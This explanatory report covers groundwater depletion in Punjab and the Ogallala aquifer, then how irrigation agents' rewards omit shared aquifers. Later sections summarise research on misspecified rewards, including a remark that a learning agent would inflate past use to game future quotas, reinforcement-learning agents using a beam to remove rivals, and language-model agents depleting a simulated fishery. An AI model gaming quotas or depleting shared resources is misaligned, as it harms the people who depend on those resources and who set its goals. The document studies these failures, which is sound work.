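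Free electricity doesn't cover the cost of drilling. Kamal Vatta, also of Punjab Agricultural University, told NDTV that small farmers suffer most because they may be unable to afford deeper wells. So scarcity restrains some pumping in Punjab by shutting out the poorest farmers, whether or not they pumped much. Large farms that can afford deeper wells still pay nothing for the electricity they pump with.

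Local government may make this worse. *Run On The Reservoir* (Bhogale and Khedgikar, 2024) examines how Indian districts, which help direct farm credit and public works, behave when they share groundwater. Its data cover India as a whole. The study compared places where several districts split a drainage basin fairly evenly with places where one district holds most of it, and found that the difference was larger where water moves easily underground. On permeable ground, moving from weak to strong competition between districts raised the share of cropped land irrigated with groundwater by 4 or 5 percentage points, against an average of 21 percent. Wells were about 5 percentage points more likely to be defunct, although that estimate is statistically weak.

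The competing districts also lent more to farmers and took up fewer projects to restore groundwater. Twenty officials whom Bhogale and Khedgikar interviewed described no negotiation between districts. The head of a district typically stays only 18 to 24 months. As with the farms in the example, much of the harm falls on other people, and much of it arrives after the officials have moved on.

### Attempts at repair

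Punjab's best-known groundwater rule limits how early farmers can plant rice. They used to transplant seedlings into flooded fields well before the monsoon, when much of the water evaporates in the heat and almost all of it has to come from wells. A 2008 ordinance, which became law the next year, banned sowing rice nurseries before 10 May and transplanting before a date the state sets, which the ministry gives as 15 June. Anyone who breaks the rule faces a penalty and has to pay for the destruction of the seedlings.

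This outside rule is easy to check, because an inspector can see a flooded field from the road, while checking how much a farmer pumps would require a meter on every well. But its effect is limited because it doesn't change the farmer's reward. After 15 June, a farmer with free power can plant as much rice as before and pump as much water as the crop needs. In 2017, eight years after the law, extraction was still 166 percent of the extractable resource. It might have been higher without the law, but the law didn't stop the overdraft.

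The delay also made air pollution worse. Later transplanting means a later harvest, which leaves farmers little time to clear the straw before they sow wheat, and burning it is the quickest way. Balwinder-Singh, McDonald and colleagues (2019), in *Tradeoffs between groundwater conservation and air pollution from agricultural fires in northwest India*, found that the delay had concentrated the fires into a shorter period in November, with peak fire intensity about 39 percent higher. Cool, still November air traps smoke near the ground. Farmers already burned straw before the law, but the law moved much of the burning to a time when the smoke does more harm, an effect its designers could not have predicted by looking at groundwater alone.

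Punjab has also tried paying farmers for electricity they don't use. In 2018 it began a voluntary pilot called Paani Bachao, Paisa Kamao ("save water, earn money"), which gave each participating pump a quota of electricity and paid its owner 4 rupees for every unused kilowatt-hour. Power is still free under this scheme, but farmers have a reason to switch off the pump because they earn money by using less. The Central Ground Water Board has advised the state to review free power and put a price on water, but that would be politically harder because farmers would notice the loss at once.

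The four-farm example gives a rough idea of how large the payment would have to be. At a depth of 20 metres, the electricity to lift one unit of water costs 1. If the state paid each farm 1 for every unit it left in the ground, each farm would pump 9 units instead of 10, just as it would if it paid for its power, and the aquifer would keep falling. To bring each farm down to the 5 units that recharge supplies, the payment would have to be 5. The state would also have to avoid setting the quota too high, or it would pay farmers for leaving water they never intended to pump.

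The state promotes crop diversification, encouraging farmers to replace rice with maize, cotton, sunflower, vegetables, millet and pulses. The results so far are poor. In 2026 rice covered more than 90 percent of the land that Punjab's farmers planted for the summer season. Farmers have little incentive to switch, because they pay nothing for the water that the other crops would save, and few of those crops have a buyer as reliable as the state.

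The extraction percentage is a better measure, but officials who judged Punjab by it alone could repeat the original mistake, because it covers only the quantity of water. A block could go from "over-exploited" to "safe" while its water remained unfit to drink. In the board's 2024 report, 296 of the 908 samples tested for uranium exceeded the limit of 30 parts per billion, and about one sample in eight had too much nitrate. Mittal explains that concentrations of uranium, fluoride and salts often rise as wells draw on deeper sediment.

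## What happened to the Ogallala aquifer?

The Ogallala aquifer lies under the High Plains of the United States, from South Dakota to Texas. It is the largest part of the High Plains aquifer, which extends under eight states, and most people on the plains use the two names interchangeably. Unlike farmers in Punjab, farmers there pay for the energy that runs their pumps. This gives them a reason to pump less, but they have still drained parts of the aquifer. Each state sets its own rules, and Kansas has tried several, so the region also provides some evidence about which rules slow the loss of water.

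### A large stock with little recharge

Large-scale pumping began around 1950. The US Geological Survey estimates that by 2019 the aquifer had lost about 286 million acre-feet, or roughly 9 percent of its water, and still held about 2.9 billion. Some parts of the aquifer lost a larger share than others. Several inches of water a year seep down to it in Nebraska's Sand Hills, but less than one inch does under much of western Kansas and the Texas Panhandle, where a field of corn can take more than ten inches of irrigation in a summer.

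Some areas of the aquifer have less than 40 percent of their original water left, according to KCUR's *Kansas farming is critical to the state's economy* (2026). USGS hydrologists found that the water table in Wichita County, in west-central Kansas, fell about 1 to 2 feet a year between 1950 and 1978. In KSAL's *Groundwater Use Control Area Established in SW Kansas* (2026), Earl Lewis, who oversaw Kansas's water rights as chief engineer until November 2026, said that reversing a total depletion could take hundreds or thousands of years.

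Most of Nebraska is in much better condition. Western Livestock Journal's *NE groundwater levels continue to decline amid drought* (2026) summarizes a state university report based on nearly 5,000 wells. Nebraska's farmers run more than 97,000 irrigation wells, yet in most of the state the water is within 20 feet of its level before irrigation began. After several years of drought, the water level fell by an average of 0.29 feet between spring 2024 and spring 2025. Some places have seen far larger changes since irrigation began, with the water falling more than 130 feet in some and rising more than 120 feet in others.

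Nebraska also has 23 Natural Resources Districts, local bodies that regulate groundwater, but water levels have dropped severely even in some counties that have them, including Chase, Perkins, Dundy and Box Butte. Wells are dense in those four counties, rain is comparatively scarce, and little or no surface water seeps down to replace what farmers pump. So recharge probably explains more of the gap between Nebraska and western Kansas than regulation does. Comparing rules within Kansas removes some, but not all, of the difference in recharge.

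### Rights to more water than the aquifer receives

Texas follows the rule of capture, which its supreme court adopted in 1904. A landowner may pump as much water as he can use from under his own land and, with narrow exceptions such as malicious pumping, owes nothing to a neighbour whose well runs dry. Local groundwater districts can now set limits, but the underlying rule gives landowners nearly open access. In the Texas part of the aquifer, the water level has fallen by more than 40 feet on average.

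Kansas looks much stricter. A landowner needs a right from the state, which caps how much he can pump each year, and in a shortage the oldest rights take priority. But the state granted too many rights. Kansas Public Radio's *Kansas farmers and wetlands vie for water* (2025) describes the effect on the Quivira wildlife refuge in central Kansas, which has held rights to water from Rattlesnake Creek since the early 1960s. The creek depends on groundwater, and the state later approved hundreds of other rights for wells nearby. State investigators concluded that since the 1970s the refuge has often received less water than it was entitled to because the creek was too low. Seniority did little to protect the refuge, partly because no single well was enough to dry up the creek.

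A limit has no effect if it is higher than the amount people want to pump. In the four-farm example, a right to pump 10 units a year would change nothing for farms that look only at this year's profit, because they pump 9. Kansas had individual limits for decades while the water level under its western counties kept falling.

Generous rights can lead farmers to pump water they have no use for. Lewis said that some farmers expect the state to base future limits on past use, so they keep their use high (Carpenter, 2026, *Retiring Kansas water engineer anticipates more legal conflict as resource scarcity grows*). He thought people in southwest Kansas were probably irrigating bare corn stalks as he spoke, simply because they had water left under their rights. Crop insurance has a similar effect. Moore (2024) reported that farmers who want to claim for a failed crop have to prove they watered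 it enough, so they keep spraying millions of gallons on plants that are already lost.

### How the farmers of Sheridan 6 limited themselves

Sheridan 6 covers parts of Sheridan and Thomas counties in northwest Kansas. Its irrigators began meeting about the falling water table in November 2008, according to the Kansas Water Office's *Sheridan 6 LEMA Economic Analysis*. They had no good legal way to bind themselves until April 2012, when the legislature created the Local Enhanced Management Area, or LEMA. Under this law, a local groundwater district drafts a plan, which becomes binding if the chief engineer approves it. The district submitted the Sheridan 6 plan to the state in July 2012, and the state issued the final order in April 2013 after two public hearings.

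The rule gives each irrigator 55 inches of water per acre over five years, an average of 11 inches a year. *Monitoring the Impacts of Sheridan County 6 Local Enhanced Management Area* (Golden and Guerrero, 2015) describes this as a cut of about 20 percent. Because the limit is a five-year total, a farmer can irrigate heavily in a drought and make up for it in a wet year. The limit also prevents the problem that India's micro-irrigation programme ran into, since a farmer who installs more efficient sprinklers still can't pump more than the allocation.

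*The Impacts of a Local Enhanced Management Area on Groundwater Use* (Lambert, Golden and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent evaluation and uses records from individual wells from 2013 to 2023. Its method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in water use inside the area and subtracts the change over the same period at comparable wells that the rule didn't cover. This removes the effects of factors common to both groups, such as drought or the price of corn. Lambert and colleagues found that the rule cut water use per acre by 16 percent and pumping costs by $5.48 an acre. The irrigated area did not change significantly, so total pumping must also have fallen by about 16 percent.

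The 16 percent estimate may overstate what a similar rule would achieve elsewhere, because farmers who vote to restrict themselves are probably keener to save water than most. It may also understate what the rule achieved in Sheridan 6. The surrounding district, GMD 4, later adopted its own LEMA and asked the state to renew it for 2023 to 2027. If some of the comparison wells were in that district, they were also under restrictions for part of the period, and the estimate is too low.

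Profits seem to have held up. A summary of Bill Golden's evaluation of the first five years, in AgManager.info's *Documents & Presentations by Bill Golden*, describes lower water use and good economic returns. That is surprising if an inch of water produces about 15 bushels of corn, as the farmer Roger Holmes told a meeting in southwest Kansas. Sheridan 6 farmers' 16 percent cut was about two inches, so by Holmes's figure they would lose 30 bushels an acre, worth roughly $120 at the corn price KCUR's report implies. The $5.48 they saved on pumping would offset little of that loss.

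The most likely explanation is that the last two inches produce much less than the average inch. In the four-farm example, too, each further unit of water is worth less than the one before. Cameron-Harp (2025) notes in *Alternative approaches to meet GMD3 Q-Stable targets* that farmers can absorb a small cut by irrigating more efficiently, watering fewer acres or rotating different crops, but that each further inch costs more to give up. The good results in Sheridan 6 are therefore little evidence of how cutting water use by half would affect a farm's profit.

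### Why a modest cut can slow the decline so much

The water table responds more strongly to a cut in pumping than one might expect. Across the northwest district, irrigators pumped about 427,000 acre-feet in an average year, and the water fell by about 0.60 feet. Farm Progress reports an estimate by James Butler, a hydrologist at the Kansas Geological Survey, that cutting pumping by 23 percent, to about 330,000 acre-feet, would hold the level steady. This implies that about 330,000 acre-feet flow in each year and that the decline comes entirely from the 97,000 pumped beyond that.

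If the relationship is a straight line, the water level should have fallen about 1.3 feet in 2012, a very dry year in which irrigators pumped 535,895 acre-feet. The measured fall was a little over a foot. The same line implies that a 16 percent cut in pumping across the district would remove about 70 percent of the decline. Sheridan 6 has its own balance of inflow and pumping, so this is only a rough guide to what happened there.

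The Kansas Press Association's *For decades, Kansas ignored the water crisis out west* (2026) reports that the northwest district has slowed its depletion by as much as 44 percent. By Butler's figures, that would require cutting pumping by only about 10 percent.

However, a water level that holds steady at first might not stay steady. The inflow is much larger than local rainfall could provide. Some of it is probably irrigation water draining slowly back from the fields, and some comes from neighbouring parts of the aquifer. If farmers pump less, less water drains back, and they may have to cut pumping again later.

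### Southwest Kansas and the 2023 law

Groundwater Management District 3 covers 14 counties in the driest corner of Kansas and is the largest of the five districts the state set up in the 1970s. It was once stricter about pumping. According to the Kansas Department of Agriculture's *Arkansas IGUCA*, the district asked the state to step in along the Arkansas River, and the chief engineer issued an order there in 1986. In later decades the district hoped to bring in water by aqueduct from the Missouri River. In 2022 it trucked 6,000 gallons of Missouri water about 400 miles west to show that the idea could work, at a cost of more than a dollar a gallon. Farmers in Hamilton County petitioned to leave the district that year, complaining that it spent little on conservation and obstructed programmes meant to slow the aquifer's decline, as the Pagosa Daily Post's *Kansas Farmers Brace for Irrigation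 Reductions in Effort to Save Ogallala Aquifer* recounts.

State legislators also lost patience, and in 2023 they passed House Bill 2279. It required every district to identify its problem areas by July 2024 and, by July 2026, to submit a plan for dealing with them. The law applied statewide, but Sunflower State Radio's *‘Time for a reckoning.’ Kansas farmers brace for water cuts* (2024) describes it as aimed squarely at the southwest. If a district's plan did not reasonably address its problems, the chief engineer had to write one for it.

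In February 2026 the district was proposing to reduce water use by 27.7 percent and stabilize the aquifer within 20 years. Its board also wanted to limit the cut at each well to 10 percent so that no single farm suffered too much. Those two aims conflict unless the district makes the cut in stages. Three successive cuts of 10 percent come to about 27 percent, but the water table keeps falling in the meantime.

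When Lewis ruled on the plan, he estimated it would take 40 to 50 years, compared with the 25 the state expected. At that pace, he said, farmers would pump some parts of the aquifer dry. The state had already sent the plan back for revision once and received only minor changes. The district had also asked for $10 million to compensate its water users or give them an incentive, which Lewis considered unusual for a conservation plan.

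On 20 November 2026 he rejected it and declared an intensive groundwater use control area, which lets the state limit pumping to less than water rights allow. The order sets a five-year allocation for every right except domestic ones, so it covers feedlots and dairies as well as irrigation. The first period runs from January 2028 to December 2032, according to *Action plan issued for southwest Kansas groundwater level declines* (Fortozo, 2026).

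The cuts vary by water right, and each holder learns the size of his cut by letter. Trevor Ahring, the district's engineer, told Kansas Reflector columnist Max McCoy that some farmers would receive less than 15 percent of their basic water right. Many rights allow far more pumping than their holders use, so the cut in actual use can be much smaller than 85 percent. For example, a farmer who has a right to 24 inches but pumps 6 would have to cut his use by 40 percent, about twice the cut that Sheridan 6 accepted, if he received 15 percent of his right.

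Ahring also objected that the state held no public hearing before issuing the order. The state has promised meetings where water users can ask questions, but the allocations are already set. According to Justia's copy of the *Kansas Administrative Regulations*, the chief engineer must hold a review hearing within seven years of the order becoming final, which could be after the first allocation period ends. Users can get a hearing sooner if 5 percent of those affected sign a petition. Lewis expects lawsuits, but the order stays in force in the meantime unless an appeal suspends it, according to the copy of the statute published by GMD2, another Kansas district.

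Others think that Kansas is asking for too little. A month before the order, Moore (2026), in *Groups are upset about plans to save water in western Kansas*, reported complaints that the region's plans ask too much and that they ask too little. The district makes both complaints about the state's plan. Ahring says that it will devastate some family farms and that, unlike the district's own plan, it won't stabilize the aquifer. Lewis calls the state's plan the more aggressive of the two. Both of Ahring's complaints could be true if the order cuts some farms deeply and leaves others nearly alone. Checking this would require adding up the allocations in each part of the district and comparing each total with the amount of pumping that would keep the water level there steady.

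### How to divide a cut

People who agree on the total reduction can still disagree about how to divide it. Cameron-Harp examined three ways of reaching the same reduction in southwest Kansas. The first sets a single limit in inches per acre, which requires the largest cuts from the heaviest users. The second cuts everyone by the same percentage of their past use, which spreads the burden more widely but takes water from people who were already careful with it. Holmes made this complaint about the district's proposal. The third cancels the newest rights first, which respects seniority and narrows the gap between the water promised by rights and the water available. It is also expensive, because the farms that lose their rights give up their most valuable inches of water along with their least valuable ones.

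Basing cuts on past use also encourages the behaviour that Lewis described, and the four-farm example shows why. Suppose the farms expect a rule that will limit each of them to 60 percent of its average pumping over the previous ten years. At a depth of 20 metres, a farm that maximizes each year's profit pumps 9 units and will later be allowed 5.4. If it pumps 10 instead, it loses 0.5 a year on water that isn't worth lifting, but its later allowance rises to 6, and the extra 0.6 units are worth about 2 a year. Ignoring discounting and the falling water table, it recovers the ten years' loss in less than three years under the rule. A learning agent would find the same strategy if its training covered the years before and after the limit.

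Cameron-Harp suggests putting most of the cut on people who always pump their full right and less on those who have held back. Another option is to combine a percentage cut with a floor and a ceiling, such as 9 and 15 inches. The state fixed the southwest allocations as of 20 November 2026, so extra pumping in 2027 shouldn't increase anyone's share. But farmers can still pump up to their full rights until the limits take effect in 2028.

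Trading could lower the cost of any of these schemes. A farmer whose allocation is too small for irrigated corn could sell it to a neighbour who needs slightly more. Cameron-Harp would restrict trades to nearby wells and require pump tests, since otherwise people could sell water their wells can no longer produce.

### Why Sheridan 6 found it easier

Measurement doesn't explain the difference between the two areas, because irrigators in both meter their wells and report their use to the state each year. This makes pumping limits enforceable in a way they aren't in Punjab, but Kansas had good pumping records for years before it used them to reduce anyone's pumping.

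The size of the group probably matters more. The Sheridan 6 irrigators farm in parts of two counties over one stretch of the aquifer, and over four years of meetings they could work out what their neighbours would accept. More than 200 farmers came to a single meeting about the southwest plan. The aquifer's condition varies widely across their district, and the reduction needed to hold the water level steady differs from place to place.

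Farmers in a small area can also be more confident of keeping what they save. When the state took its data to meetings in western Kansas, many farmers asked whether somebody else would use the water if they didn't. *Western Kansas farmers are wrestling with how to save their water source* (Moore, 2024) quotes an official named Wilson, who answered that it wouldn't flow to Wichita or Oklahoma and that "The water conserved is here to stay." His answer addresses the worry about distant users, but a neighbor could still pump the water. Sheridan 6 helps mainly by setting a rule that binds the neighbor too.

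Local people wrote both the Sheridan 6 rules and the plan that the state rejected. This makes Sheridan 6 weaker evidence for the view it is often cited to prove, that farmers should write their own rules, which is in line with Ostrom's findings on how communities manage shared resources. The rejected plan's 10 percent ceiling put individual farms ahead of the aquifer, as might be expected from a board that answers to irrigators across thousands of square miles. Local plans have run into trouble elsewhere too. GMD1's *Wichita County LEMA Renewal* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the state sent back a renewal of the Wichita County plan with required changes. According to the Great Bend Tribune's *Kansas Farm Bureau supports water rights holders in GMD 4*, the state's Farm Bureau is backing water-right holders in the northwest who want to intervene in the review of the district-wide plan.

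The state had the power to impose limits in both cases but had used it sparingly, mainly for political reasons, Lewis told Carpenter. Southwest Kansas could therefore ignore the possibility of limits for decades. After the 2023 law set a deadline, a district where talk of pumping less had been taboo proposed the first significant cuts in its history. The deadline also gave farmers three years' warning of the limits, and some apparently watered corn stalks during that time.

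## What do the rewards of irrigation agents count, and what do they leave out?

Farmers in Punjab and Kansas decided for themselves how much to pump. Several research systems can now make that decision for a field each day, and their designers have published much of the scoring method. None of the systems described here tracks a shared aquifer, and at least one counts water as wasted when it would help refill the aquifer.

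### What goes into the score

Mímir, the system in which a language model proposes an amount of water and a simulator checks it, has one of the more careful scores. Liu and colleagues call it control cost, and lower is better:

control cost = a × irrigation + b × crop stress + c × runoff + d × deep percolation

Irrigation is the depth of water applied. Crop stress is the sum of the amounts by which soil water falls below a set threshold. Runoff is water that leaves the field over the surface, and deep percolation is water that sinks below the roots. The weights *a* to *d* are the same for every site and crop, but the paper doesn't give their values.

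Liu and colleagues tested Mímir by replaying past weather from potato fields in Michigan and corn fields in Texas and Colorado. Mímir applied 2.58 millimetres of water, about 51 percent less than the 5.32 millimetres in the farms' historical schedules. Those depths are far too small for a whole season of irrigated corn, so they are presumably averages over a shorter period, which the paper doesn't specify. The tests didn't compare yields, and nobody grew a crop using Mímir.

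The score does penalize an agent that saves water by underwatering the crop. A controller trained by reinforcement learning applied only 0.35 millimetres of water and had the worst score of the five methods, 924 against Mímir's 101 (lower is better). A simple rule that refills the soil once half its usable water is gone scored 134, only a third higher than Mímir, even though it applied about four times as much water, which is a very large difference in pumping for an aquifer.

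Mímir's reward at least deducts something for every millimetre of water the agent applies. But the deduction per millimetre is the same in rainy Michigan as at Bushland, Texas, which lies over the Ogallala aquifer, and it would stay the same if the water table fell by 100 feet. The simulator tracks water only in the top 60 centimetres of soil. Water the soil can't hold drains out of the bottom of the model and counts as a loss in the score.

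The cotton controller *NDRL* bases its reward on the harvest and adjusts that reward on each irrigation date. The agent earns a bonus for giving a larger-than-average dose of water when the crop is short of both water and nitrogen. It loses the same amount for a large dose when the crop is short of neither, and it also loses reward for a small dose when the crop is short of both. It incurs a heavy penalty of 5,370 points once the season's irrigation reaches 537 millimetres. This penalty works as a limit on pumping, but the control plots at the Xinjiang farm already received 537 millimetres, so the limit can prevent growth in water use without correcting any existing overdraft.

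In simulations, the controller raised cotton yield by 4.7 percent over the best competing method in both test years, and yield per unit of irrigation by 5.6 and 5.1 percent. Irrigation therefore fell by less than 1 percent, and nearly all of the gain in yield per unit of irrigation came from extra cotton.

An irrigation system can have several agents and still leave out a shared resource. *A Semi-Centralized Multi-Agent RL Framework for Efficient Irrigation Scheduling* (Agyeman, Decardi-Nelson and colleagues, 2024) divides one large field into zones. A coordinating agent decides whether to irrigate that day, and a local agent in each zone decides how much. In an evaluation at Lethbridge, Canada, the system used 4.0 percent less water than a competing method. All the agents work for the same farm, however, and the model treats each zone as a separate column of soil, with water moving mainly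 up and down.

The reward for the wheat agent described earlier also leaves out the aquifer. This is understandable, because a single field hardly moves the water table and a farmer who buys a controller is paying for a better harvest. The omission matters once the same software runs on thousands of fields, which together can lower the water table.

### Why water saved on a field may not stay in the aquifer

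Suppose a farm pumps 100 millimetres of water onto a field. The crop uses 80, and the other 20 sink past the roots and eventually reach the aquifer again as return flow. A better controller pumps only 80 millimetres, all of which the crop uses. Metered pumping falls by 20 percent, and Mímir's score would improve on both irrigation and percolation, but the aquifer's net loss is 80 millimetres in both cases.

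The same bookkeeping works for any field. Over a season in which the soil ends about as wet as it began, rain and irrigation together equal runoff, percolation and evapotranspiration, which is the water that evaporates or that plants give off as vapour. If all the percolation reaches the aquifer, then

net loss from the aquifer = irrigation − percolation = evapotranspiration + runoff − rain

For a given amount of rain, a controller helps the aquifer only if less water leaves the land as vapour or runoff. Mímir's penalty for runoff encourages this, but its penalty for percolation doesn't. Cutting irrigation helps only to the extent that it also reduces evapotranspiration or runoff. A controller can reduce evaporation from wet soil without harming the crop, but large reductions in evapotranspiration usually mean less growth.

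Penalizing percolation can make sense because the farmer has paid for the energy to pump the water, and the water can carry nitrate down with it. It may also take decades to reach a deep aquifer, and some may never arrive. But the penalty is a poor measure of how much water is left, because percolation can return water to the aquifer.

### When better irrigation leads to more pumping

The calculation above assumes that the farmer keeps the same crop on the same land. A farmer who can irrigate the same field with less water may switch to a thirstier crop or irrigate more land. Economists call this the rebound effect, and it can be large enough to cancel the saving. William Stanley Jevons described it for coal in 1865.

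The best-known evidence on irrigation comes from western Kansas, where government programmes paid up to 75 percent of the cost of better equipment. Most of the upgrades were to "dropped nozzles", which hang just above the crop from a centre pivot, a long sprinkler arm that circles the field. Engineers generally assume that an ordinary pivot gets 85 percent of its water to the crop and one with dropped nozzles gets 90 percent, so the same crop should need about 6 percent less pumping.

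Pfeiffer and Lin (2010), in *Does Efficient Irrigation Technology Lead to Reduced Groundwater Extraction?*, used records from about 20,000 wells a year between 1996 and 2005 to model which crops farmers planted, how many acres each crop got, and how much water the farmers then pumped. The average well pumped 129 acre-feet. For a given set of crops, a well with dropped nozzles pumped 11 acre-feet less than one that flooded the field, and a well with an ordinary pivot pumped 15.4 acre-feet less. But corn growers with dropped nozzles planted about 26 more acres of corn than those who flooded their fields, and once Pfeiffer and Lin included such changes, they found that the efficient systems pumped more in total.

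That comparison can't establish cause and effect, because a farmer who already wants to grow corn may buy better nozzles for that reason. Pfeiffer and Lin therefore looked at how much subsidy money each county received, assuming that the money affected crops and pumping only by leading farmers to install the nozzles. They estimated that a 1 percent increase in the share of land under dropped nozzles raised extraction per farmed acre by 1.7 percent, compared with ordinary pivots.

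The size of this effect is hard to believe. Pfeiffer and Lin calculate that putting about 3,300 more acres under dropped nozzles in an average county increases water use by 8,800 acre-feet a year. That is 2.7 extra acre-feet per converted acre, while the average irrigated acre in these counties received only about 0.9 acre-feet in total. Perhaps the subsidy money went to counties where irrigation was already growing for other reasons.

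The direction of the effect has more support. Li and Zhao (2018) also studied Kansas and found that pumping rose moderately after farmers adopted a similar technology. About half of the increase came from irrigating more land and growing crops that need more water, and the rest came from heavier watering. The increase was generally larger for farmers with larger water rights, which is consistent with farmers needing spare rights to expand.

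Even the direction of the effect is in some dispute. *Efficiency and Water Use* (Cameron-Harp and Hendricks, 2025) shows that a standard statistical method, two-way fixed effects, can give the wrong sign when farms adopt a technology in different years. The method partly uses early adopters as the comparison group for later ones, although the early adopters' water use may still be changing. *A Clean SWEEP?* (Picciotto, 2025) notes that this could bias Li and Zhao's estimate and Pfeiffer and Lin's 2014 version of the Kansas study.

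Picciotto's study compares farms that won a California irrigation subsidy with similar farms that applied and didn't get one. She estimated evapotranspiration from satellite data, which reflects the effect on the aquifer better than pump meter readings do. On average, the subsidy changed neither crop choice nor water use. Funded farms that installed micro-irrigation used less water, but other funded farms used more, which offset almost all of the saving. Farms with access to surface water switched to crops that need more water, while farms that relied on groundwater alone did not.

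Rebound is common enough to plan for, but it may not always exceed 100 percent. Cameron-Harp, who helped show the weakness in the earlier estimates, still advises that subsidizing technology won't conserve water unless something else limits total water use.

Basavappa and Pommer Muñoz offer a model of when better technology makes matters worse. Farmers share an aquifer over two seasons. Each one's yield is the logarithm of λ*x* + *m*, where *x* is the water pumped, λ is the efficiency of irrigation and *m* is the moisture from rain. Pumping costs *x* times the depth *D*. A number θ between 0 and 1 describes how much of his effect on next season's water level a farmer ignores. If he ignores all of it (θ = 1), his best choice is

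x = 1/D − m/λ

With *D* at 0.1 and *m* at 4, doubling λ from 1 to 2 raises pumping from 6 to 8 for a farmer who ignores the future. For a farmer who considers the future, a higher λ also makes water saved for next season more valuable. Whether he pumps more depends on his patience and the risk of drought, among other things, and even a social planner might pump more. But Basavappa and Pommer Muñoz prove that above some value of θ, better technology always widens the gap between what farmers pump and what a planner would choose.

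Their Indian data also show that, in the areas where each farmer's pumping most affects the others, the micro-irrigation programme led farmers to pump more in years of normal rain and less in dry years. They had used up water that would have been worth more in a drought.

An irrigation agent whose reward ends at harvest behaves like the farmer with θ = 1. Whether it pumps more after an upgrade also depends on the crop. The model's yield function is logarithmic, so extra water always adds some yield, but a real field can have enough water. In the four-farm example, at a depth of 20 metres, sprinklers that made each unit of water go 25 percent further would reduce each farm's pumping from 9 units to about 7.4. If each farm also irrigated 25 percent more land, its pumping would instead rise to 9.2. A controller that manages only one field would never decide to irrigate more land, but its owner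 might.

### Why an agent runs down whatever its reward omits

Irrigation is one case of a more general problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when it does harm to give an agent a reward that covers only part of what a person wants. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each.
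- The attributes all draw on a limited resource, so past some point more of one means less of another.
- The agent's reward rises with each attribute it includes and doesn't depend on the others.
- The agent keeps improving its reward until it gets as close as possible to the highest value it can reach.

These assumptions imply that if the agent ever reaches a steady state, every attribute its reward omits will be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the agent could lower it a little, spend the freed resource on something its reward includes, and score better, so it would not be in a steady state.

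An example with two attributes is enough to show the effect. Suppose a farm owner has 100 units of water, and an agent can turn each unit into one unit of harvest or leave it underground. The owner values both the harvest and the water left underground, each with diminishing returns, and his welfare is √(harvest) + 2√(water left). The agent's reward is the harvest alone.

| Harvest (the agent's reward) | Water left | Owner's welfare |
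|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 20 | 80 | 22.4 |
| 36 | 64 | 22 |
| 64 | 36 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

For the first 20 units, the agent's reward and the owner's welfare rise together, and the owner would have good reason to think the agent works well. By 64 units, his welfare has fallen back to its starting level. The agent continues until the water is gone, when his welfare is half what it was before he switched the agent on.

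The damage depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. If something had stopped the agent with 36 units left, the owner would have lost nothing overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if, for any level of welfare, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Compact here means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. This condition usually holds when every attribute has diminishing returns. When it fails, they can construct a partial reward that an agent maximizes while the person's welfare keeps returning to an acceptable level.

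### How well the theorem describes an aquifer

An aquifer fits the theorem insofar as harvest and stored water compete for the same water and a reward for yield counts only the harvest. But the theorem also assumes that the agent can always gain by taking more, and an agent rewarded for yield stops irrigating when more water no longer helps the crop. If recharge covers everything the crops can use, the aquifer is safe even though the reward ignores it. The same controller could therefore be harmless in Nebraska's Sand Hills but deplete the aquifer in western Kansas.

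Farms also need stored water for later harvests, so draining an aquifer reduces what they can grow. The theorem leaves this out because it assumes fixed limits on what is possible. An agent rewarded for yield over fifty years would have a reason to save some water even if its reward included no term for the aquifer.

The unlimited loss is less of a worry, because farms that reach an aquifer's floor can usually still pump each year's recharge.

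The theorem understates the difficulty in one respect. It concerns one agent and one person, so a reward is complete if it covers everything that person cares about. That isn't enough when farms share an aquifer. In the four-farm example, even the patient farms reached the floor because each counted only its own bills.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest stopping the agent from changing the attributes that its reward omits, which is the idea behind impact penalties. They also suggest revising the reward as conditions change. In the example, the owner would let the agent pursue the harvest for 20 units and then change its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee that such revisions help, but only if the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. Aquifers change slowly, which should make it easier to react in time. But Kansas had decades of measurements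 before its legislature set a deadline for acting on them, so the harder part may be getting people to change the goal.

Designers can't solve the problem just by listing more attributes, either. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that reward functions, like contracts between people, inevitably leave gaps, even when they are well engineered. People fill the gaps in a contract partly by considering what their community thinks is wrong, and the paper proposes building AI that can do the same. For groundwater, that would help only where the community already disapproves of heavy pumping. In Punjab and southwest Kansas, heavy pumping was ordinary farming practice for decades, so an agent that had learned the local norms would probably have pumped as much as everyone else.

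## Do AI agents deplete a shared resource when each pursues its own goal?

Researchers have tested this by giving groups of AI agents a simulated resource to share. Most groups deplete the resource when it is scarce. It is less clear why, and the right remedy depends on the cause, since an agent that ignores other users needs a different correction from one that ignores future supply.

### Agents that learned by trial and error

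Perolat and colleagues built a video game in which agents pick apples. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the game restarts after 1,000 steps. Each agent learned separately by reinforcement learning, and its reward was the apples it picked itself.

An agent alone on the map learned to harvest sustainably, but groups at first did not. For about 900 games, agents in groups got better at finding apples. Then they became so quick that they stripped the map of apples about halfway through each game. At the low point, they picked fewer than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they had wandered at random.

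Harvests recovered because the agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Firing earned no reward, so they stopped doing it early in training. Once apples were scarce, removing a rival left more for the agent that fired, and after about 1,500 games the beam was keeping enough agents out of play for the apples to regrow. The total harvest rose to slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned to harvest much less sustainably.

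In another experiment, only one agent in twelve had the beam. That agent took over a territory, harvested sustainably inside it, and collected more apples than the others. It resembles Scott's sole owner, except that it got its property by force. Inequality was also higher on maps with areas that an agent could easily guard.

### Language models in a fishery

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave a similar problem to language models. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, fishing ends permanently. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and to factories polluting a river.

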